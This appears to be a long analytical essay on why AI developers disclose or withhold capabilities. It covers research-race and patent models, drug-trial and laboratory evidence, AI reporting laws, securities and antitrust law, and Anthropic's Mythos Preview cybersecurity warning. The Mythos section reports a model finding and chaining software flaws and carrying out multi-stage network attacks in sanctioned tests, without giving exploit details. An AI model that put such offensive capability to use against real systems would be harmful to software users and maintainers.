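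This judgement deserves only moderate confidence because in Darrough's and Gal-Or's models, rivals respond by changing their output or prices while their technology stays the same. An AI rival can also respond by improving its own AI system, perhaps with a hint from the disclosure. These models therefore understate the likelihood of pursuit and omit the most important part of the competition, which models of research races include.

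### What a rival learns in a research race

When a competitor passes a milestone, a rival learns that the problem is solvable and that it is further behind than it thought. These two discoveries pull in opposite directions. Suppose that the rival puts the chance that the problem is solvable at f, and that it expects an even chance of winning the race if it is. With a prize of V, research is worth fV/2 to the rival before the news. After the news it knows that the problem is solvable, but its chance of winning has changed to w, so research is worth wV. The news makes research more attractive when:

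w > f/2

A rival that was already 90% sure the problem was solvable becomes keener to pursue it only if it still has more than a 45% chance of winning. For a rival that was only 20% sure, the threshold is 10%. The more a success surprises a rival, therefore, the more likely it should be to encourage pursuit rather than deter it.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models developers that warn the public about dangerous capabilities. In this model, news of progress similarly encourages a rival that can still catch up and discourages one that cannot. Ding also summarises two other recent papers. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that signal both feasibility and a wider lead, and find that firms disclose them when deterrence is the stronger effect. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing its research.

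An earlier version of that work, *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), questions the usual assumption that firms know each other's position in the race. It finds that when progress is private, a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not revealed one. If research cost nothing, a rival that had fallen behind would lose nothing by carrying on, so learning of the breakthrough could not make it quit.

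AI research easily meets the condition about cost, but a large AI company is unlikely to quit because a competitor is ahead. Second place can still be very profitable, and the company can use the same chips to serve its existing customers. Its main decisions are how fast to go and what to work on. Deterrence is therefore more plausible for a narrow project with one prize, such as proving a particular theorem, than for developing better general models. Even then, rivals may pursue the prize while it is still open. According to Ding, OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough.

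### Silence that makes a rival give up

A developer can also discourage a rival by hiding a success. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms working on a two-stage project. Neither knows whether the first stage is solvable, and both pay to keep trying. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. If the firm says nothing, it works on the second stage alone but risks having to share the first reward if its rival finds the same solution.

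While firms disclose every success at once, silence is discouraging. Let α be the initial chance that the first stage is solvable, and H the rate at which each firm would then solve it. After a time t without success, both firms put the chance at:

αe^(−2Ht) / (αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α)

The 2 appears because each firm learns from the other's failure as well as its own. With α at one half and H at 0.1 a month, a firm that knew only of its own failure would put the chance at 35% after six months. The rival's silence lowers it to 23%. A firm without a solution eventually gives up, once the chance is too small to justify the expense.

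A firm that succeeds early discloses its solution, because its rival will not quit for a long time and may well find the solution itself. A firm that succeeds later, when its rival is closer to quitting, hides the solution and waits for the rival to quit. The unique symmetric equilibrium therefore has three periods. Firms disclose any success in the first, hide any success in the second, and drop out in the third if they still have not succeeded.

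Competition can reduce the chance that anyone finishes the project. Song and Zhao find that when the first stage is likely to be solvable but research is expensive, a single firm is more likely than two competing firms to complete both stages. The competing firms quit too soon because they worry that they have fallen behind.

Whether firms disclose first or hide first depends on the assumptions, however. Song and Zhao contrast their result with a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, in which a solution becomes more valuable as its owner develops it, and firms hide a result until it is mature. That model is closer to the situation of an AI developer that expects to keep improving a method for several more months. Song and Zhao's model better fits an idea that most of the field has tried without success. If one laboratory then gets the idea to work, it has a reason to stay silent because its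 rivals are pessimistic about the idea.

### Publishing to change the race

Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000), in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, argue that a firm can prolong a patent race by publishing some of its research. An inventor can get a patent only for a sufficient advance over what is already public, so publishing makes the patent harder to get. This gives a firm that is behind time to catch up. It may also help a firm that is ahead, because a longer race costs more and may discourage its pursuers. They present evidence that IBM has used disclosure in this way.

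This patent strategy matters less in AI if developers protect their methods mainly through secrecy and speed. But a developer with little chance of leading might do something similar by publishing its methods or model weights to make the leader's advantage less valuable. Unlike the patent strategy, this would work by helping everyone else catch up.

An innovator may also publish useful knowledge to show a competitor how strong it is. In *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, Anton and Yao analyse an innovator whose production cost is private and whose patent a court might overturn. Helping the competitor in this way may be worthwhile if it convinces the competitor that the innovator has low costs. The signal is credible because the innovator gives up something valuable to send it. Similarly, an AI company might publish a good method to suggest that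 it has better ones in reserve.

### Evidence from patents

*Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) combines the product market and the research race in one model. A technology leader can announce that it has applied for a patent, or it can wait for the patent office to publish the application, usually after 18 months. A follower learns from the announcement that the leader has succeeded, and then decides whether to invest in its own research.

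The follower's response depends on how similar the two firms' research is. Write θ for the follower's initial chance of success and τ for the correlation between the projects, from 0 to 1. Once the follower knows that the leader has succeeded, its own chance rises to:

θ + τ(1 − θ)

If θ is 30%, the news raises the follower's chance of success to 37% when τ is 0.1 and to 86% when τ is 0.8. At the lower τ, the announcement can deter the follower, because its prospects have barely improved and it may have to pay for a licence even if it succeeds. At the higher τ, the announcement can trigger an investment that the follower would not otherwise have made, so the leader may stay silent even in a market where it would otherwise gain from revealing its strength.

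The researchers tested the model's predictions with 1,797 American press releases from 2015 to 2021 that announced pending patents. They classified 310 industries by how firms respond to each other. In 159 of them, firms tend to hold back when rivals expand, as when they compete on output, and 35% of these industries had at least one announcement. In the other 151, where firms tend to match their rivals, the share was 30%. That difference could be chance. A finer measure of competition gave a statistically significant result in the predicted direction once the researchers accounted for the share of very small firms, which often announce patents to attract investors.

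They also found fewer announcements in industries where firms' research was probably more similar. This result was statistically stronger but indirect, because they measured similarity by comparing companies' product descriptions in annual reports, and they observed whether firms made announcements but not how rivals responded.

If the model is right, the leading AI developers have reason to stay silent, because τ is probably high among them. They also seem less able than the leader in the model to charge a successful follower for a licence, which removes one source of deterrence.

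### Evidence from drug trials

Evidence about how rivals respond comes from the pharmaceutical industry, where researchers can follow individual projects. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, examined what firms did after a competitor disclosed that it had started an early-phase clinical trial. Other firms invested less in the trial's therapeutic area when the competitor was strong in that area, and more when it was weak. The size of the response also depended on the responding firm's strength and on how relevant the disclosure was to it.

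The research-race calculation predicts this pattern. Any competitor's progress makes a treatment look more feasible, but a strong competitor also reduces others' chance of winning. In AI, the pattern suggests that a small laboratory might drop a project when a leading developer announces the same thing, while leading developers would have reason to speed up when a weaker company showed that something was possible. The drug evidence gives little guidance on how two leaders of similar strength would respond to each other.

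Rivals also respond to news of failure. A 2007 American law required drug companies to publish detailed results of their clinical studies. Hsu, Lee and colleagues found in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* that companies then suspended more of their ongoing projects and started fewer new ones, mainly because they learned from one another's failures. A company that keeps a failure private therefore leaves its rivals to spend money on the same mistake. AI developers have the same reason to keep quiet about training methods that didn't work, even though those methods reveal nothing impressive about their models.

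A competitor's success can also make a firm less open. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* reports that the approval of a competitor's drug made a firm 13% less likely to report its own trial results. The firm's reasons for silence outweighed any added pressure from investors of the kind that other banks faced after Citibank's disclosure.

Deterrence is probably more common among drug companies than among AI developers. A patent can keep competitors away from a successful drug for years, and a firm can leave one therapeutic area and work in another. AI developers build general systems that compete in many markets at once, so they have fewer other markets to move into.

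Some evidence from contests is closer to AI research. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares phases of competitions in which participants could see the best current solutions with phases in which they could not. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same length of time. Participants in the open phases could build directly on the leading solution, so the result shows how much rivals gain from a published method. An announcement without the method would presumably help them much less. The study also counts all records equally, and many were small improvements.

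### Evidence from the laboratory

Researchers can rarely tell from field data what a silent firm knew, but they can control what it knows in an experiment. For *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, Jansen and Pollak (2014) recruited 210 students in Cologne, most with a background in business or economics, to play the managers of two competing firms. Demand was either low or high. A player who learned which it was could reveal it to the competitor or conceal it, and then chose an output or a price. The main part of the experiment lasted 50 rounds.

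When players compete on output, theory predicts that they will reveal only low demand, to discourage the competitor from producing. When they compete on price, they should reveal only high demand, to encourage the competitor to charge more. The players leaned strongly in these directions:

| Type of competition | Players who could learn demand | Low demand revealed | High demand revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
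| Output, identical products | One | 98% | 46% |
| Output, identical products | Both | 86% | 56% |
| Output, different products | One | 82% | 14% |
| Price, different products | One | 39% | 95% |
| Price, different products | Both | 42% | 85% |

They also revealed far more than they should have. At the end, Jansen and Pollak asked players to commit to a rule for what to disclose in each case. Of the 90 who did so in four of the output treatments, 42 chose the predicted strategy, but 39 chose to reveal everything. Jansen and Pollak suggest that some players may have felt that withholding information was a form of lying. A developer's staff might have similar scruples, which would make the developer more open than its interests alone suggest.

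One treatment produced the opposite of the predicted result. Demand was low 90% of the time, and one player had a 30% chance of learning the level of demand while its competitor had a 90% chance. The competitor usually knew demand already, so disclosure mainly showed that the less informed player knew it too. That player should have concealed low demand and revealed high demand, because a competitor that saw it knew demand was high would have expected it to produce more and reduced its own output. Instead, less informed players revealed low demand 94% of the time and high demand only 37% of the time.

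The players, students who earned about €21 each, apparently considered what a competitor would learn about the market from a disclosure, but overlooked what the competitor would learn about the players' own plans. AI executives have much more at stake and more time to think, so they may avoid this mistake. If they don't, they will worry about showing rivals what is possible but underestimate how much a display of strength could deter them, and so stay silent more often than the theory predicts.

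## What regulators, courts and investors do with a disclosure

Governments can create risks for developers whether they disclose or stay silent. A developer that reveals a strong model may take on new duties or face calls for a ban, while one that stays silent may break a reporting law or mislead investors who later sue.

Both effects fit into the fixed-cost model. Let capability be evenly spread from 0 to 1. Write D for what the state's response to disclosure costs a developer, and s for the expected penalty for silence. A developer at the disclosure threshold T is indifferent when:

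T − D = T/2 − s

The threshold below which developers stay silent is T = 2(D − s), where D is the cost of disclosing and s is the expected penalty for silence. If D is 0.2 and there is no penalty, developers below 0.4 stay silent. An expected penalty of 0.05 lowers the threshold to 0.3, and a penalty of 0.2 lowers it to zero, so every developer discloses. A law that raised D and s by the same amount would leave the threshold unchanged.

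### What developers must report

The main reporting rules come from California, New York and the European Union, although New York's don't take effect until January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force for companies that signed it |
| Risks of a released model | Public summary, by the day of release | Public risk documents | Report to the EU's AI Office |
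| Internal use | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months | Confidential summary to the state every three months | Part of the report on each model |
| Serious incidents | To the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | To the state | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days |

SB 53 imposes its fullest duties on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. The statute does not list a general measure of capability among the required disclosures, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the release report as covering the model's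 capabilities. A developer would have to disclose a large advance in mathematics, for example, only if it affected the assessment of catastrophic risk.

Developers must publish the report when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger one. The developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Plural Policy's digest of the bill, these summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. Outsiders will learn little more about incidents. The state must publish annual reports from January 2027, but the information in them will be anonymous and aggregated, according to a California Legislature analysis.

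New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as close to California's law, with additions on incident response, ownership, penalties and oversight. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the duties may grow, because the act lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

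The European approach relies less on the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU AI Act, under which developers report directly to regulators. Signatories to the code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the act, are expected to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. They are expected to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The EU amended the act in July 2026, but the postponements described that month in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* were for high-risk AI systems, a separate category.

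Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose or make public. Investors and rivals therefore get most of the required information at about the time they can test the model themselves. The law lets developers decide what the public learns about the gap between their internal and public models.

### When a capability brings new duties

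A duty that starts at a certain level of capability gives developers just above that level a reason to be vague. Suppose a duty costing 0.1 applies to any developer that has shown its capability to be 0.7 or more. A developer at 0.75 that publishes its exact score keeps only 0.65, so it would have done better with a slightly weaker model. If it published nothing, investors would take it for a weak developer, but it could avoid the duty by publishing its result on an easier test, which proves only that its capability is at least 0.69.

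Investors will realise why a developer might choose the easier test, and they will value everyone who does so at the group's average. If the group runs from about the line, L, up to some level U, the developer at U is indifferent when:

U − D = (L + U)/2

So U = L + 2D. In the example, developers from about 0.7 to 0.9 all publish the easier test, and investors value them all at about 0.8. A duty that costs 0.1 therefore leaves investors unable to tell developers apart across a range twice that wide. A forecaster should expect exact scores from developers well below the line or far above it, and vague wording, old benchmarks and "at least" statements from those in between.

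Vague disclosure protects developers only if the regulator has to wait for proof. If the regulator could act on the same inference as investors, it would conclude that the whole group was over the threshold.

The trigger for the duty therefore matters. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can't avoid that threshold by publishing an easier test, and the leading developers exceeded the threshold long ago. California law holds developers to the capability thresholds they write into their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to set those thresholds high or describe them vaguely. They can't change them quietly, though, because they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

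President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 instructs officials to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days (A&O Shearman, *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*).

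The order expressly creates no mandatory licence, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Doing so could add a month to the gap between internal and public release, which now lasts from weeks to a few months.

Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. A developer that doesn't know the threshold for coverage can't aim just below it, so it may be cautious over a wider range of scores. Outsiders who don't know the threshold either will struggle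 to tell that caution from weakness.

Designation might also benefit a developer, because it would mean that the government had found the model unusually capable, and the developer could help choose which partners get early access. If those benefits outweighed the delay, D would be negative and developers just below the line would try to look more capable. But the order lets officials decide how much of the classified assessment to share, so a developer may not be able to advertise the result.

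Federal policy remains mostly voluntary. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the commitment as self-regulation. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Auditors could make more claims checkable, but the public will benefit only if the companies let them publish their findings.

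A binding law could change the balance between disclosure and silence. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Blocking a model because of what its developer revealed would raise D, and overriding state reporting laws without replacing them would lower s, so together these changes would favour silence.

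### Pricing in a ban

Developers also have to consider bills that may never pass. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

The cost of disclosing such a trait is not the whole cost of the ban, because a ban would also apply to a developer that had kept quiet. Only the extra chance of enforcement counts. Suppose the bill has a 2% chance of passing. If it passed, a developer that had disclosed a listed trait would have a 90% chance of losing its model, compared with 50% for one that had stayed silent. The expected cost of disclosure is then:

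0.02 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.008

That is 0.8% of the model's value. A cost proportional to capability must reach about half of that value to stop unraveling, so this one is much too small. Even a 20% chance of passing would raise the cost only to 8%.

The bill is more likely to affect how developers word their disclosures. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) is a priority for the next Congress. A developer can describe the same result as a research speed-up or as a step towards self-improvement, and the first description is now safer.

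An alarming disclosure could also make a ban more likely. A ban would hurt the whole industry, but the developer that made the disclosure would bear only its own share of the harm. Its rivals may therefore want it to disclose less than it would choose to.

### What a company selling shares must disclose

American securities law doesn't require companies to disclose everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. An AI company may say nothing about its next model, but if it tells investors that the model is on schedule, it can't leave out that the main training run has just failed. The rule also covers private share sales, so it applied to AI companies even before they planned to go public.

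A company making a public offering must also file a registration statement that describes its business, its main risks and any known trends likely to affect its results. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company if the document leaves out an important fact that it should have included, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The standard disclosure items don't specifically require the company to say what an unreleased model can do. It must include that information only if it is important to investors and another requirement covers it, or if leaving it out would make the document misleading.

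In practice the law puts much more pressure on companies to disclose bad news than good news, because investors sue when they have paid too much for their shares. If a company sells shares while hiding an unusually strong model, the buyers get a bargain and have little reason to sue. Securities law is therefore a good explanation for why a developer discloses a failed training run, a security breach or the loss of a major customer, but a poor one for why it discloses a capability lead.

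A dangerous capability can be both good and bad news because it may increase sales and provoke regulators. Companies usually warn that regulation or misuse could harm the business. Such a warning can mislead if the harm has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived part of a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had described security problems as a possible risk after discovering a flaw in one of its products. An AI company would face a similar problem if it warned that thieves might steal its models when it already knew of a theft.

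Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. The most visible effect so far is that rivals can learn more about its resources. A filing on 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). A private competitor can learn a good deal from that figure about how much Anthropic can train and run, without publishing its own.

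The filing also makes optimistic forecasts riskier. American law protects listed companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but that protection excludes initial public offerings. Rules against promoting shares outside the official documents add to the risk, although a company can still publish the kind of factual product information it has regularly given customers. Anthropic should therefore keep publishing ordinary model reports but say less about what future models will do.

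Once its shares are listed, Anthropic will also have to avoid giving important information only to analysts or to shareholders who might trade on it. It can still brief an evaluator such as METR that agrees to keep the information confidential. Going public should therefore increase what it reveals about its finances, contracts and problems more than what it reveals about unreleased models.

### How lawsuits make silence good news

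If courts punish companies for hiding bad news, investors may find silence reassuring. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a firm whose value switches at random between high and low. The manager sees each change and must pay to prove that the value is high, but can admit for free that it is low. Outside news may expose a low value, and a manager who has hidden it then risks a fine.

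Let the firm's share price, p, equal the chance investors give to a high value. While the firm stays silent and no outside news arrives, the price changes at the rate:

κ(p̄ − p) + (μ + h₀ − h₁)p(1 − p)

The first part moves the price towards its long-run average, p̄, at speed κ, because old information becomes stale. In the second part, μ is the rate at which outside news exposes a low value, h₀ is the rate at which firms with bad news admit it, and h₁ is the rate at which firms with good news prove it. Silence is good news when μ + h₀ is greater than h₁, because bad news would then be more likely than good news to have come out by now.

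Even when the fine for hiding bad news is large, firms in equilibrium admit it only some of the time. If every firm admitted bad news at once, investors would treat silence as proof that all was well, and a firm with bad news would then have a strong reason to stay silent.

Suppose sound firms suffer permanent damage at a rate of 10% a month, and outsiders discover hidden damage at a rate of 5% a month. The fine for hiding damage equals the benefit a manager gets from 12 months at the full share price of 1. The expected fine is therefore 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 a month, so a manager hides damage as long as the price is above 0.6. If proving good news costs more than it is worth, the price of a silent firm falls from 1 to 0.6 in just under six months. Damaged firms then start to confess at a rate of 20% a month, which is exactly enough to hold the price of silent firms at 0.6.

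The risk of lawsuits also reduces the disclosure of good news. Marinovic and Varas find that a firm stays silent when investors undervalue it moderately, and pays to prove its value only when they undervalue it severely. Tougher courts can therefore leave investors better informed while saving firms the cost of disclosure, which is especially useful when the proof would reveal trade secrets. If an AI developer faced a credible threat of punishment for hiding a security failure, it could reassure investors by staying silent, without publishing how its security works.

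The model depends on a real chance that concealed information will be exposed. Marinovic and Varas give the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Four employees had told the government about two studies that the company had concealed. In an extension of the model, a whistleblower who can earn a reward decides whether to investigate. Some firms will then hide bad news however large the fine is, because nobody would pay to investigate if every firm were honest. The whistleblower tends to investigate firms that have performed poorly and been silent for a long time.

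Another extension gives the product a fixed life, as with a drug under patent. Firms then delay bad news and release much of it shortly before the product expires. AI models have short commercial lives, so a developer might admit a model's faults when its replacement is nearly ready. The prediction is weaker for faults that the replacement is likely to share.

A developer is rarely liable for failing to announce that its new model is mediocre, so although μ may be positive, the fine is close to zero. Investors can therefore reasonably draw some comfort from a listed company's silence about security breaches, but much less from its silence about benchmark scores.

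### Telling a rival in private

A developer might want to tell one competitor how far ahead it is, perhaps to discourage that competitor, without informing everyone else. Antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts may treat an exchange of private plans as evidence of such an agreement, and sometimes as a violation in itself. Detailed information about future plans is the riskiest to share, particularly in an industry with few competitors. Customers can use a public announcement to decide what to buy, but they gain little from a private message. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

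A safety motive might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging cheap, unsafe work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers tacitly agree to advance no faster than safety research does. A court might see an explicit agreement to do this as competitors restricting what they offer customers, even if it reduced the risk of disaster.

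On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

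Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since each leader may hold the view independently. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new rule. A conditional statement, such as "we will slow down if our competitors do", is riskier because it resembles an offer that a rival can accept. If the subscribers win, developers will have to be more careful about public statements as well as private ones.

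In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until the law is clearer, a developer that wants a rival to know something has good reason to publish it or share it through an evaluator or a government agency. An intermediary helps only if it doesn't become a channel for coordinating prices or release dates. The same legal risk makes it harder to warn competitors privately about a hazard.

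### Does regulation encourage concealment?

The case that it does starts with when the duties apply. If a developer must publish a report only when it releases a model, it can postpone the report by using the model internally for longer. If a bad test result brings restrictions, it can test less. Charnock and colleagues also warn that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. The ban on misleading statements in SB 53 adds a smaller incentive, since a short summary contains fewer statements that might turn out to be wrong. (The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.)

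Supporters of mandatory reporting can reply that a mandate removes the choice of whether to disclose. A large developer can't lawfully release a new frontier model in California without publishing its risk summary, even if the results are unflattering. Mandates can also make companies' remaining silences more revealing. For example, internal risk assessments could be scored from 0, the most alarming, to 1, the most reassuring. If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company has no assessment, Dye's model implies that companies scoring below 0.41 can stay silent. If a reporting law reduces that chance to 10%, the threshold falls to 0.24, even though the assessments stay confidential.

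SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must normally describe what kind of information they removed and why, so readers know that something is missing, and keep the full version for five years.

But a mandate removes a developer's discretion only where someone can check compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to do this and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports on internal models are hard to verify. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, though, because regulators can later use the written record against them.

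SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the fines are too small to have much effect on their own. A developer that complies is probably more worried about its reputation, a lawsuit from investors or a stricter law. Those concerns are strongest for a released model, because customers can compare the published report with what the model does. The public can't check an internal model this way, and the state receives only a summary, so the argument that regulation encourages concealment is more convincing for internal models.

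## Safety warnings that also reveal progress

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement gave that software's maintainers a reason to start fixing it, but it also revealed Anthropic's progress to OpenAI and Google. A developer that finds a hazard by testing its own model can rarely warn defenders publicly without also informing its rivals.

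### What Anthropic showed and withheld

Over several weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three cases in which the maintainers had already fixed the software. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The second was in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine.

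Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Google was one of the partners, so at least one rival had some direct experience of the model.

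In a separate technical post the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that maintainers had not yet fixed more than 99% of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of these flaws, they published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that it matches. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the maintainer about the flaw. The hash therefore makes a claim that nobody can check at first verifiable later, although it can't show that the model found the flaw without help.

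Some checks were available sooner. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and found that the model was an improvement on earlier ones. When testers gave it network access and told it to attack vulnerable networks, it could carry out attacks with several stages.

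Rivals could learn a good deal from these results. In an earlier test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it scored 83.1% on the CyberGym cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival that believed this would conclude that Anthropic was ahead in much more than security, and that its own models might soon develop the same skill.

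Anthropic disclosed some of its method for finding flaws, which was simply to give the model a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. It did not explain how it had trained the model.

### What OpenAI did next

A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the expansion of a programme that places fewer restrictions on vetted security workers. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organisations two days later. On 7 May, two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI began offering a security version of that model too, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5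 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

OpenAI's public statements were cooler than Anthropic's. The April post objected to the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". On 21 April, Sam Altman discussed Mythos in the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. Ding reports that he described Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing".

Timing alone does not show that Anthropic's warning caused OpenAI's moves. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's April programme would be a response to the one OpenAI began in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the start of OpenAI's programme to 5 February and includes $10 million in credits for defenders. OpenAI issued its own warning that day. Fortune (2026) quoted Altman as saying that the new GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal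 risk scale. The programmer Simon Willison nevertheless saw OpenAI's later release as a reaction to Anthropic, and in *14th April 2026* (Willison, 2026) he called GPT-5.4-Cyber "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos".

The warning may have affected when OpenAI built its security models, only when it announced them, or neither. Ding points out that the public record can't settle this. An outsider would need to know what OpenAI had scheduled before 7 April. Even if OpenAI were shown to have responded to the warning, that might not count as pursuit, because giving defenders more access to an existing model is different from starting the next training run early. OpenAI's quick start on the Navier–Stokes problem is better evidence that it reacts to news of others' progress, but that news was about mathematics and was not a safety warning.

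### A warning that proves only the hazard

Ding asks why a developer would publish a warning that might speed up a rival, and what the rival should conclude from it. The model resembles Wagenhofer's, in which investors and an opponent see the same disclosure, but defenders take the place of investors. It has four steps:

1. A developer tests its model and privately learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a hazard. It also knows whether it has reached a valuable research milestone. Developers that have reached it are "advanced".
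2. If it has evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. Without evidence, it can't warn.
3. Defenders act on a warning, which makes an accident less likely.
4. A rival sees whether there was a warning, and either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up.

The warning in the model proves that the hazard is real but does not describe the developer's progress. The rival can still infer that the developer is more likely to be advanced, because advanced developers find hazards more often. In Ding's example, a fifth of tests find a hazard. Of the developers with hazard evidence, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of those without it.

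Speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the developer is advanced, because there is then a lead worth contesting, and nothing otherwise. It costs 3, plus another 3 if the hazard is real, because rushing is then more dangerous. If m is the rival's estimate of the chance that the developer is advanced, speeding up after a warning pays when:

10m − 6 ≥ 0

So m must be at least 60%. Before any news, the rival puts m at 22% and would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up, so it keeps to its plan.

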